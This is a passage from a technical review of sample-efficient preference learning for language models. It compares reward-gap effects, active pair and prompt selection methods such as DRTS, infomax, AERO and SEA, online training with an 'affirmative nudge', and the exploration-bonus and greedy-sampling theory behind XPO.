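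However, experiments by Pan and colleagues suggest that a moderate gap is enough. They also trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT and used a separate reward model to rate the responses. When they kept the preferred responses fixed and widened the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 reward points, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by only 1.4 percentage points. In a second test, widening the gap from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the score by 0.8 percentage points. Using better preferred responses with about the same gap raised it by 7 to 9 percentage points. They conclude that the quality of the preferred response matters most.

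This conclusion conflicts with Geng and colleagues' finding that improving the preferred responses helped little once they matched the model's own level. Neither position fully explains the *ActiveUltraFeedback* results. Double Thompson sampling had better preferred responses than DRTS but produced a much weaker policy. Random pairs had an average gap of almost 1 point, well above the 0.55 at which Geng and colleagues saw gains level off, but produced only about a third of the gain from DRTS. The three studies measured quality with different judges, so a threshold from one may not apply to another.

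The reward gap between the two responses can also be too large. Preference data is often made by sampling several responses from the policy, scoring them with a reward model, and pairing the highest with the lowest. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200. The preferred responses scored higher, but the resulting policies did not improve consistently and often got worse.

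The rejected responses caused the problem. Xiao and colleagues got better results by rejecting a response about two standard deviations below the average score instead of the worst one. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, pairing this response with one that scored two standard deviations above the average gave a win rate of 48%, about 3 percentage points more than pairing the best and worst responses. Pairing two responses that were both well above average gave only 35%. Training loss was lowest on the most extreme pairs, which suggests that the policy overfitted to differences that were too easy to learn. Their practical method pairs the best of all the samples with the worst of five random ones. A rule such as DeltaUCB, which always selects the pair with the widest plausible gap, could have the same problem when there are many candidates.

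For reasoning problems, the kind of gap between the two responses matters as well as its size. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on pairs of worked solutions to mathematics problems. The rejected solutions always came from the same three-billion-parameter model, while the preferred ones came from models with up to 49 billion parameters. Using preferred solutions from stronger models hardly changed the mathematics scores but steadily improved performance on science and programming, which the training data did not cover.

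Lee and colleagues then had a judge rate the solutions on five qualities, including whether each step followed from the last. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in this step-by-step coherence matched or exceeded training on all 16,500. Whether the final answer was correct mattered less, and the model improved slightly even when trained on pairs in which the preferred solution was wrong and the rejected one was right. Selecting pairs this way shortens training but doesn't reduce labelling, since the judge has to rate every solution first. DRTS and DeltaUCB are meant to predict the gap before any solution is rated.

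### Why the two studies can both be right

The 2024 and 2026 experiments used their labels for different purposes. Dwaracherla and colleagues needed a reward model that could pick the best of 100 responses. Its ranking of the other 99 didn't affect the result, so labels on close contenders for first place were valuable. *ActiveUltraFeedback* used the pairs as training data, and DPO learns little from two responses of nearly equal quality.

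The candidates also came from different sources. In the 2024 experiment, Gemini Nano generated all 100, so even the best were responses that the model could already produce. In 2026, the best candidates came from models up to 80 times the size of the one in training. Comparing two of these best candidates resembles the pairings that made the model worse in Geng and colleagues' experiments. When *ActiveUltraFeedback* restricted the pool to its 15 largest models, DRTS gained 0.017, compared with 0.112 for the full pool. With the five largest and five smallest models, it gained 0.090. A rule that seeks large gaps therefore needs a pool that contains them, and samples from a single policy may not.

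Double Thompson sampling also produced a poor reward model in 2026, which these differences do not immediately explain. The reason may be how each study tested its reward models. The 2024 test used new responses from the same model that had written the training pairs. The 2026 test used RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, and a reward model trained almost entirely on excellent responses has had little training in recognising bad ones. The two ensembles also started differently. The one in *ActiveUltraFeedback* used features from a reward model that other developers had already trained on preferences, so it could probably identify the strong responses from the beginning. Double Thompson sampling would then have been comparing responses of nearly equal quality almost at once. When an ensemble starts from an ordinary language model, the responses it ranks highest vary more at first, so its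 early comparisons cover a wider range of quality.

The two versions of infomax also differ. Dwaracherla and colleagues measure how much the members disagree about which response wins. *ActiveUltraFeedback* computes upper and lower bounds for each response separately, then measures the width of the resulting interval for the preference. If one member scores both responses 1 and the other scores both −1, each member predicts an even chance, so the 2024 version measures no uncertainty about the winner. The 2026 version combines one response's upper bound with the other's lower bound and gets an interval from 12% to 88%, so it can select pairs for labeling that every member scores as a tie. The poor results for infomax in 2026 may not apply to the original version, which is close to the rule Asghari and colleagues use while their policy is training.

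Neither study tested DRTS or DeltaUCB with best-of-100 selection. The nearest evidence comes from Dwaracherla and colleagues, who tested a variant of Boltzmann exploration that pairs the highest-scoring response with a second one drawn at various temperatures. At high temperatures the second response is close to a random candidate, which usually widens the gap between the two. The variant did no better than ordinary Boltzmann exploration at any temperature, so a wider gap did not appear to help when the goal was to find the best response.

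## Choosing queries while the model is being trained

*ActiveUltraFeedback* and the 2024 experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues both chose pairs from the responses of models that stayed fixed during labeling. When the policy learns from each batch of labels, the responses available for comparison keep changing. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system for this case that updates the policy, the reward model and the uncertainty estimate after every 64 labels. With a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, it needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. The uncertainty estimate accounts for only part of this reduction.

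### One cycle of training

A reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices stands in for the rater. One cycle runs as follows.

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. The 16 responses to a prompt form 120 pairs. For each pair, the 100 ensemble members predict the probability that the rater prefers one response to the other. The system picks the pair on which these predictions have the highest variance, which is the infomax rule.
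3. The simulated rater chooses between the two responses in each of the 64 selected pairs.
4. The system updates the reward model's best estimate on the 64 choices, and then updates the ensemble members.
5. The policy takes a gradient step on the same prompts, using two pairs for each: the pair that the rater saw, and the responses with the highest and lowest scores from the updated reward model.
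6. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts and takes another gradient step. It again uses two pairs per prompt, the highest-scoring response with the lowest and the second-highest with the second-lowest. The rater sees none of these.

The policy therefore trains on 256 pairs per cycle, though the rater has labelled only 64 of them. Even on those 64, the policy learns from the reward model's prediction rather than the rater's choice. This reuse of labels may explain why Asghari and colleagues got much weaker results when they removed the reward model and updated the policy directly. Their best version without a reward model did somewhat better than offline training but was not competitive with the full online method.

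One prompt in the experiment was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, so a choice between them would not show which sentiment is correct. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral".

Infomax fell far behind in the 2024 experiment, where labels on poor responses were mostly wasted. Here the policy also trains on the lowest-scoring responses, so errors in scoring them affect what it learns. The candidates should also improve as the policy does, leaving infomax fewer poor responses to pick. Asghari and colleagues do not compare infomax with double Thompson sampling in this setting, so these are only possible reasons for the different result.

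### The affirmative nudge

The policy update is a variant of REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992 that changes a response's log-probability in proportion to a signal. For a response $y$ paired with $y'$, the main part of the update is

$$\Big(p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12 + \epsilon\Big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $p$ is the reward model's prediction and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant that Asghari and colleagues call the affirmative nudge. Another term keeps the policy's token probabilities close to those of an anchor policy.

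Without the nudge, the win rate rises for a number of batches and then collapses. Asghari and colleagues observe the same pattern in earlier online algorithms. Developers can return to a version of the policy from before the collapse, or delay the collapse by lowering the learning rate. Both remedies gave lower win rates than the nudge, which prevented the collapse without lowering the learning rate.

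Every pair enters the update in both orders. Adding the two orders together gives

$$\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\big[\nabla \log \pi(y) - \nabla \log \pi(y')\big] + \epsilon\big[\nabla \log \pi(y) + \nabla \log \pi(y')\big].$$

The $p - \tfrac12$ part favours the better response over the weaker one. The $\epsilon$ part adds mild supervised fine-tuning on both responses equally. If $p = 0.7$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the signals are +0.25 for the better response and −0.15 for the weaker one. Without the $\epsilon$ part, they would be +0.20 and −0.20.

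Weaker downward pushes may be safer because the probability that a response loses can go to any other response. Suppose a policy produces response A 10% of the time, response B 80% of the time and a garbled response C 10% of the time, and the reward model prefers A to B. The policy computes these probabilities from a score for each response, called a logit. If an update raises A's logit by 1, lowers B's by 1 and leaves C's unchanged, C's probability still rises from 10% to 15%, because B loses more probability than A gains.

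This does not fully explain the benefit. If the responses were ordinary draws from the current policy, the average of $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ would be zero, because probabilities add up to 1, and the nudge would not affect the average update. But the system trains on selected responses, such as the best and worst of 16. If $\mu$ is the distribution of selected responses, the nudge moves the policy, on average, in the direction that reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$. The policy therefore learns to imitate responses like the selected ones, all of which it generated.

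Research on off-policy training, in which the responses do not come from the current policy, supports this interpretation. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on school mathematics problems. Plain REINFORCE substantially damaged the model as training became more off-policy, which the paper attributes to responses with negative rewards.

The nudge has the same effect as lowering REINFORCE's baseline, the value it subtracts from each reward, from ½ to $½ - \epsilon$. Arnal and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, proved that off-policy REINFORCE improves the policy if the baseline is below the expected reward. The average of $p$ over both orders of a pair is exactly ½, so any positive nudge meets that condition. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that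 lowering the baseline is equivalent to adding a term that trains the policy to imitate responses from an older version of itself.

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, connect a lower baseline to pessimism, the principle that a learner should be cautious where it has little data. Without pessimism, their guarantee requires data that cover everything any candidate policy might do. With a lowered baseline, the learned policy is guaranteed to do about as well as any policy whose responses the data cover, even if the data don't cover other policies' responses. Their analysis concerns a fixed dataset from another policy, whereas most of the mismatch in Asghari and colleagues' system comes from selecting among fresh responses, so the analysis applies there only by analogy.

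### Fresh responses and uncertainty

Asghari and colleagues compared four training methods.

| Method | Source of the responses | Choice of pair | Policy updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Initial policy | Random | After all labels are in |
| Periodic | Most recently retrained policy | Random | Retrained from the start every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Current policy | Random two of 16 | Every 64 labels |
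| Information-directed | Current policy | Highest variance among 16 | Every 64 labels |

The periodic, online and information-directed methods all did much better than offline training as labels accumulated, and the information-directed method did best. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, also notes that periodic and plain online training helped, but less than the information-directed method. Uncertainty-driven selection therefore seems to improve training beyond the benefit of fresh responses.

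The size of each contribution is less clear, because Asghari and colleagues give a reduction factor only for the full system. Suppose plain online training needed 50,000 labels to reach the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000 and the information-directed method with 20,000. Online training would then reduce the number of labels needed fourfold, and information-directed selection would reduce it a further 2.5-fold, for a tenfold reduction overall. If plain online training needed 100,000 labels instead, the two reductions would be twofold and fivefold.

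The comparison between the online and information-directed methods comes closest to testing the effect of using uncertainty to choose pairs, but the methods also have different reward models. The online method's reward model has a linear output layer, which the information-directed method replaces with a network that has two hidden layers of 1,024 units each. This network supplies the scores that train the policy, so some of the improvement could come from a better reward model. A fairer test would use the larger network in both methods and select pairs at random in one of them.

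The difference between offline and online training also has several causes. Online training uses fresh responses, updates both models in small steps, and adds the nudge. The periodic method separates some of these effects, but only at larger budgets. Its first 25,600 labels all concern responses from the initial policy, so at 20,000 labels it is still the same as offline training. By 200,000 labels it has retrained seven times.

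Asghari and colleagues also compare the final policies on a multiple-choice problem. A person walks at 10 km/h and would have covered 20 km more at 14 km/h, and the question is how far the person walked. The policy from offline training set up the right equations but made an algebra error, got 33.3 km and concluded that none of the options was correct. The policy from information-directed training reasoned that an extra 4 km/h takes five hours to add 20 km, so the person walked 50 km, which is correct. Asghari and colleagues chose the example because it was simple and extreme, so it provides little evidence of how often such differences occur.

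### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues project that their method would need one million labels to match offline training on one billion. They did not train on that many labels. They fitted a curve of the form

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to the win rates of the information-directed and offline methods and extended both curves. Here $n$ is the number of labels, $a$ is the number at which the win rate would be 50%, and $b$ determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink. A tenfold increase in labels divides the loss rate by $10^b$.

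Let $a_1$ and $b_1$ describe the information-directed method, and $a_2$ and $b_2$ offline training. Setting the two win rates equal shows that offline training needs $a_2(n/a_1)^{b_1/b_2}$ labels to match $n$ labels with the information-directed method. Dividing by $n$ gives the gain:

$$G(n) = a_2\,a_1^{-b_1/b_2}\; n^{\,b_1/b_2 - 1}.$$

The gain is a power of $n$, so it grows without limit if $b_1$ is larger than $b_2$. A rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at one million is a hundredfold increase in the gain for fifty times as many labels, so the exponent must be $\ln 100/\ln 50 \approx 1.18$, which makes $b_1$ about 2.18 times $b_2$. On these curves, multiplying the number of labels by 10 reduces the information-directed method's losses as much as multiplying it by 150 reduces those of offline training.

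The projection is sensitive to the ratio of the exponents. The table varies only that ratio and keeps the gain at 20,000 labels fixed at 10.

| $b_1/b_2$ | Gain at one million labels |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 71 |
| 2.0 | 500 |
| 2.18 | 1,000 |
| 2.4 | 2,400 |

Both curves also have to keep their shape far outside the range of the experiment. For offline training, the extrapolation runs from roughly 200,000 labels to a billion, a factor of 5,000. Extrapolated to fewer labels, the same formula implies that the two methods are equal at about 2,800 labels and that offline training is better below that. This could be checked with little labelling.

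The least plausible assumption is that both win rates approach 100%. For a prompt such as the question about sentiment, the best response may be a single word that the baseline already gives. A better policy can only tie with the baseline there, which counts as a 50% win rate. If one prompt in ten is like this, no policy can exceed 95% overall. Such a limit would eventually stop the information-directed method from improving, and the comparison would then depend on how close each method comes to it. In the 2024 experiment, win rates levelled off under every selection rule.

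The measured tenfold gain does not depend on any of this. The thousandfold figure extrapolates two fitted trends, and the experiment provides little evidence that they would continue.

### The simulated rater and the prompts

As in the 2024 experiment, the simulated rater that supplies the labels also decides the win rates. Information-directed selection may find the simulator's peculiarities, such as a preference for a certain format, faster than random selection does. Measuring win rates with a second judge that was not used in training would show how much of the gain carries over. The Weekly Salt raises a similar concern about real annotators, different mixes of prompts and stronger base models. Human raters also disagree with one another, and a reward model fitted to one simulator is never exposed to that disagreement.

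Other researchers cannot repeat the experiment exactly because the prompts come from an internal collection, the simulator is based on a proprietary model, and the published description leaves out details needed to replicate it. As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have reproduced the tenfold result.

The system also selects only responses, not prompts. In each cycle, the rater compares two responses to every prompt in the first batch of 64, even if the ensemble members already agree about all 16 responses to that prompt. Asghari and colleagues list prompt selection as future work, along with estimating uncertainty deeper inside the reward model and in the language model.

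### Selecting prompts during online training

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) tests a way of selecting prompts while the policy is learning. In each round, the policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and every member of an ensemble of reward models votes for the response it scores highest. AERO measures disagreement by the entropy of the votes, which is zero if ten members all choose the same response and 0.69 if they split evenly between two.

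AERO then divides the prompts in the batch into two groups with a method from image processing, which places the cut to maximise

$$w_0 w_1 (u_0 - u_1)^2,$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of prompts below and above the cut and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are their average entropies. The cut adapts to each batch, so developers don't have to fix in advance how many labels to request. Prompts with high disagreement go to the rater. For the others, AERO picks the pair about which the ensemble is most confident and uses the ensemble's own prediction as the label. These artificial labels train only the policy, because an ensemble that learned from its own predictions could reinforce its mistakes.

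AERO also discards pairs for which the individual members predict a preference probability close to 50%, since a label on such a pair would be mostly noise. Without this filter, results were slightly worse later in training.

Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with online DPO and SEA. Online DPO labels a random pair of fresh responses to every prompt. SEA, the active method Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, selects responses using an ensemble and also trains partly on the ensemble's predictions. The table gives final win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length, with the number of labels in brackets.

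| Method | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.1% | 29.7% | 8.1% |
| Online DPO | 12.9% (64,000) | 40.5% (38,400) | 8.8% (64,000) |
| SEA | 14.2% (45,300) | 44.4% (27,300) | 11.5% (45,300) |
| AERO | 15.3% (31,500) | 44.4% (18,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |

A separate judge decided these win rates, which avoids one weakness of Asghari and colleagues' experiment. AERO did better than online DPO on all three models with about half the labels or fewer. Its advantage over SEA was mostly that it used fewer labels, and Singhal and colleagues don't claim a clear winner on the smallest model. They trained the eight-billion-parameter model only once per method, and the online DPO scores also come from single runs. On the smallest model, online DPO's score fell from 10.2% at an earlier checkpoint to 8.8%, so differences of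 a point or two may be due to chance.

All three methods in the table use fresh responses, so freshness cannot explain the advantage over online DPO, but the artificial labels, which online DPO lacks, could. Singhal and colleagues therefore ran a control on the one-billion-parameter Llama model that sent the same share of prompts to the rater but chose them at random. Over three runs, AERO's average win rate was higher than the control's at every labelling budget they shared. This is more direct evidence for choosing prompts by uncertainty than the comparison between Asghari and colleagues' online and information-directed methods, because only the choice of prompts differs. But this comparison covers a single small model, and the reward model that supplied its labels also judged its responses.

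The result may also depend on what the learner selects and how it measures uncertainty. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random selection with Muldrew and colleagues' APL rule, using the same fresh responses and the same number of labels for both, and found little advantage for APL.

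## Exploration bonuses and the case for greedy sampling

AERO, APL and the other selection rules choose among responses that a model has already written, and in online training that model is usually the policy itself. If the policy writes a good kind of answer once in a million attempts, that kind of answer will almost never be among the 16 or 20 samples from which a rule picks two. Another group of methods changes the training objective so that the policy starts writing responses it has rarely written before.

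Theorists disagree about whether exploration bonuses are necessary. One result shows that ordinary online DPO can miss the best response for an exponentially long time. Another shows that a learner can act greedily on its current estimates and still learn at the best known rate. The two results are compatible, and the strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$, largely determines which one matters in practice.

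### A response that online DPO never tries

In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) give an example with one prompt and two responses, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0.5. The reference policy writes A with probability $e^{-1/(8\beta)}$, which is about 1 in 270,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. The KL penalty is so weak at this value that the best policy for the regularised objective writes A almost every time.

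Online DPO draws both responses from the current policy, which starts equal to the reference policy, so almost every pair compares B with B. Such a pair has the same loss under every policy, so its gradient is zero. The policy therefore does not change, and the next pair is almost certainly B against B too. After 134,000 pairs, there is a 37% chance that A has never appeared, and until it does, the policy's value is at least 1/8 below the best achievable. Offline DPO fails in the same way, so fresh responses alone do not solve the problem.

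The proof allows for about $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds of failure, which is only six rounds at $\beta = 0.05$. A larger reward gap makes the problem serious at ordinary settings too. Suppose B's reward is 0, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference policy writes A once in 22,000 attempts. The optimal policy would write A half the time, but online DPO would need about 11,000 pairs on this one prompt to have a 63% chance of seeing A even once.

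### The XPO objective

XPO, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round, the learner draws a response $y$ from the current policy and a response $\tilde y$ from the reference policy, and a rater compares them. The next policy minimises

$$\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i) \;+\; n\,L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi),$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled pairs so far and $L_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ is the ordinary DPO loss, averaged over them. The first term is the exploration bonus, and $\alpha > 0$ sets its strength. It falls when the policy makes the reference policy's responses less likely. Since probabilities add up to 1, the probability that those responses lose must go to others.

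In the two-response example, the first pair compares B with B, so the DPO loss is the same for every policy. The bonus breaks the tie in favour of the policy that writes B less often, so XPO tries A in the second round. If A were worse than B, labels comparing the two would soon lead XPO back to B.

The bonus has the most influence where the labels don't constrain the policy. Suppose the reference policy writes A 60% of the time, B 39% and C 1%, and raters have compared only A with B. A policy that writes them 30%, 19.5% and 50.5% of the time has the same DPO loss as the reference policy, because the ratio of A to B is unchanged. The bonus favours the new policy because that policy writes A and B less often. Once raters have compared C with A, the DPO loss also depends on how often the policy writes C, so the bonus can change C's share much less.

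The bonus also needs a limit, because the logarithm of a probability falls without bound as the probability approaches zero. An unrestricted policy could therefore keep lowering its loss by making A and B ever less likely. To prevent this, the theory allows only policies whose log-ratio to the reference policy is bounded. In their experiments, Xie and colleagues clipped the log-ratio inside the bonus to between −500 and 500.

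### Why the term amounts to optimism

In the derivation of DPO, the reward of a response equals its implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. This last term is also the highest value that any policy can reach on the KL-regularised objective for prompt $x$ if the reward function is $r$. Since comparisons leave a constant free for each prompt, one can choose it to make the average reward of the reference policy's responses zero. Averaging the equation over those responses then gives

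$$\beta \log Z(x) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(\tilde y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde y \mid x)}\right].$$

Making the reference policy's responses less likely is therefore the same as choosing a reward function with a high achievable value from among those that fit the labels about equally well. This is the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. The policy earns a high reward if the optimistic estimate is right, and otherwise the next labels correct the estimate. AE-Borda and APPO also rely on optimism, but they must estimate how uncertain each reward is. XPO needs no such estimate and no separate reward model.

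### What XPO guarantees

The guarantee depends on a quantity called coverability. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that training can produce. Coverability measures how well a single distribution $\mu$, chosen with full knowledge of $\Pi$, can cover the responses of every policy in it:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi,\; y}\; \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

For a single prompt, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ simplifies to the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any policy in $\Pi$ gives that response. In the two-response example, $\Pi$ contains only the reference policy and the optimal policy. The highest probabilities for A and B are each just under 1, so $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is just under 2. But the reference policy covers the optimal policy very poorly, because the optimal policy is about 270,000 times as likely to produce A.

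Xie and colleagues prove that after $T$ labels, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the best policy XPO has produced falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

$$(V + R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|\,T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}}.$$

Here rewards lie between 0 and $R$, $V/\beta$ is the limit on the log-ratio, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies. The bound has no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, so it avoids the exponential delay in the example. The theorem also assumes that $\Pi$ contains the optimal policy.

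The proof splits the policy's shortfall into two parts. The first is small if the policy gives the reference policy's responses low probability, which the bonus encourages. The second is the error in the implicit reward gap between a response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. The DPO loss reduces this error on pairs that raters have already labelled, but a new policy may produce responses that earlier policies hardly ever produced. Coverability limits the expected number of rounds in which this happens to at most $2C_{\mathrm{cov}}$.

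For a real language model, these quantities are enormous. If training could produce a policy that always writes any given string, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ would equal the number of possible strings, which is $10^{50}$ for ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. A bounded log-ratio lowers this figure, but only to $e^{V/\beta}$ in the worst case. For a model with eight billion 16-bit parameters, counting every possible setting as a separate policy makes $\log|\Pi|$ about 90 billion. The theorem is useful for comparing how methods scale, but not for predicting how many labels a language model needs.

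Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds, each with a large batch of fresh pairs. The baseline was iterative DPO, the same procedure without the bonus. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult chat prompts, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| Iterative DPO | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
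| XPO | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |

These leads are small. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can move either chat score by 3 to 4 points. XPO was also slightly behind on both scores after the first round. The experiment departed from the theory too. They sampled both responses in each pair from the current policy, although they note that this can prevent adequate exploration when $\beta$ is small. They also reduced the bonus after the first round and removed it in the third.

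### Similar bonuses, and bonuses based on counts

Two other groups proposed similar bonuses at almost the same time, in May 2024. Self-exploring language models (SELM), from Shenao Zhang and colleagues, also adds an optimistic term to the DPO loss. Value-incentivised preference optimization (VPO), from Cen and colleagues, adds the highest achievable value, $\beta \log Z(x)$, to the objective for fitting the reward. In online training, VPO favours reward functions with a high achievable value. In offline training, it reverses the sign of this term to favour low values, because no new labels will correct a mistake. Both groups reported that exploration helped. When XPO appeared, SELM had no guarantee on the number of labels, and VPO's guarantee covered only rewards that are a weighted sum of known features and depended exponentially on the KL parameter.

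Unlike these three methods, count-based methods measure how much data supports a particular reward estimate. In the simplest case, each response has its own feature and shares nothing with the others. The novelty measure $\varphi^\top V^{-1}\varphi$ from earlier then becomes $1/(n+\lambda)$ for a response that has appeared $n$ times, and the usual optimistic bonus is proportional to the square root of that measure. A response that has appeared 100 times gets about a tenth of the bonus of one that has appeared once.

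Exact counts are useless for language models because almost every response is new. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai and colleagues, 2025) estimates them with random coin flips. Each time a response appears, the method assigns it a random label of +1 or −1 and trains a small network to predict that label. Because the labels are random, the network's best prediction is the average of the labels assigned to similar responses. The square of the average of $n$ labels is $1/n$ in expectation, or 0.25 after four appearances and 0.01 after a hundred, so the network's squared output serves as an inverse count. The data-dependent bonus of Zhang, Tang and colleagues follows the same principle.

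### SEA and the comparison with XPO and APL

SEA, which Liu and colleagues introduced, also selects responses, but does so while the policy trains. It samples candidates from the current policy and picks the first response by Thompson sampling from an ensemble of reward models. If users will read the responses, SEA picks the second by double Thompson sampling. If only the final policy matters, it picks the candidate whose comparison with the first response is most uncertain. Liu and colleagues argue that Dwaracherla and colleagues used a rule designed for responses that users will read, but judged it by the final policy.

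Liu and colleagues compared SEA with XPO and APL on TL;DR, a Reddit summarisation task. XPO and APL had previously run for only a few rounds with large batches, so they reimplemented both to train fully online. All three methods used DPO. SEA needed the fewest labels to reach each win rate. In the wider experiments, SEA also did better than its baselines at three model sizes, from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, and with three preference-learning algorithms.

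This comparison does not isolate the effect of exploration. Unlike XPO and APL, SEA has a reward model that also supplies extra training labels, and the preference model that provided the labels also judged the results. Like other selection rules, SEA's Thompson sampling can only pick from the candidates it is given. In the two-response example at $\beta = 0.01$, only about one in 13,000 batches of 20 candidates from the reference policy would contain response A.

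| Method | What encourages exploration | Explicit uncertainty estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| XPO, SELM | An optimistic term in the DPO loss | No |
| VPO | A bonus for high achievable value | No |
| Count-based bonus | An estimated count for similar responses | Yes |
| SEA | Disagreement within a reward ensemble | Yes |
| APL | Entropy and the margin between implicit rewards | No |

### Why greedy sampling can work

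*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner can learn efficiently without exploration bonuses. The algorithm fits a reward function to the labels so far and computes the optimal KL-regularised policy for it. It then compares a response from that policy with one from the reference policy. The algorithm is greedy because it treats the estimated reward as correct. It still samples responses at random because the optimal KL-regularised policy is random.

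That randomness is what distinguishes the problem from an ordinary bandit. There, a greedy learner always takes the action with the highest estimate, so one unlucky result can stop it from ever trying the best action again. With a KL penalty, the ratio of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ to the reference policy is $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, as in the derivation of DPO. If every reward lies between 0 and $R$, the numerator lies between 1 and $e^{R/\beta}$. So does $Z(x)$, which is the average of such terms over the reference policy's responses. Dividing one by the other gives

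$$e^{-R/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; e^{R/\beta}.$$

The same limits hold for the optimal policy under any estimated reward in this range. A greedy learner therefore never reduces a response's probability to zero, however bad its early labels are. The upper limit also means that the reference policy must already produce every response that the optimal policy produces often, though perhaps much less often.

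For $R = 1$, the upper limit is about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. The table's third column gives the lowest probability with which the reference policy could write a response that the optimal policy writes half the time. The last column gives the constant in Wu and colleagues' regret bound.

| $\beta$ | Upper limit on the ratio | Lowest reference probability | Constant in the regret bound |
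|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 27% | 80 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 12% | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.7% | 1.2 million |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 53 billion |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 1 in 490 million | $5 \times 10^{19}$ |

### Logarithmic regret and its constants

Wu and colleagues show that the regret of the greedy policy grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. An earlier analysis had reached this rate for KL-regularised learning, but with an optimistic algorithm. The key inequality, for the policy $\hat\pi$ that is optimal under an estimated reward $\hat r$, is

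$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big],$$

where $J$ is the KL-regularised value and the average is over responses from a policy in between the two. The loss depends on the square of the error because the objective is smooth and flat at its maximum, so a small error in the reward costs very little.

After $t$ labels, the squared error is roughly proportional to $1/t$. The sum of $1/t$ over 10,000 rounds is about 10 and grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. If the loss were proportional to the error itself, the corresponding sum of $1/\sqrt t$ would be about 200 and would grow with the square root of the number of rounds.

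The labels concern responses from the greedy policy and the reference policy, whereas the inequality averages over a different policy. The proof uses the ratio limits twice to convert one average into the other, and each use costs a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. The resulting bound under the Bradley-Terry model is

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{4}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta + 1}\; d\,\log(NT/\delta),$$

for rewards between 0 and 1, where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $d$ measures how complex they are. The theorem as printed has $e^{1/\beta}$, but the proof gives the larger factor shown here. At $\beta = 0.1$, the constant is 53 billion. Since no single round can cost more than 2, the bound tells a developer nothing until tens of billions of rounds have passed.

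Wu and colleagues also cover general preferences, including cycles such as the one among the three raters described earlier. The optimal policy is then the equilibrium of a game between two policies, and the same ratio limits hold because preference probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues obtain the first logarithmic bound for this case, but the constant in the proof grows like $e^{9/\beta}$ and is about 130,000 even at $\beta = 1$.

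They acknowledge that greedy sampling has worse constants than optimism and leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. The example from Xie and colleagues suggests that some exponential factor is needed, because the greedy algorithm would also start by comparing B with B and learn nothing from the labels. With a probability of about one in three, its regret would reach at least $\tfrac{1}{16}e^{1/(8\beta)}$, or about 17,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. This lower bound is far below the upper one, so it remains unclear how much regret greedy sampling incurs at ordinary values of $\beta$.

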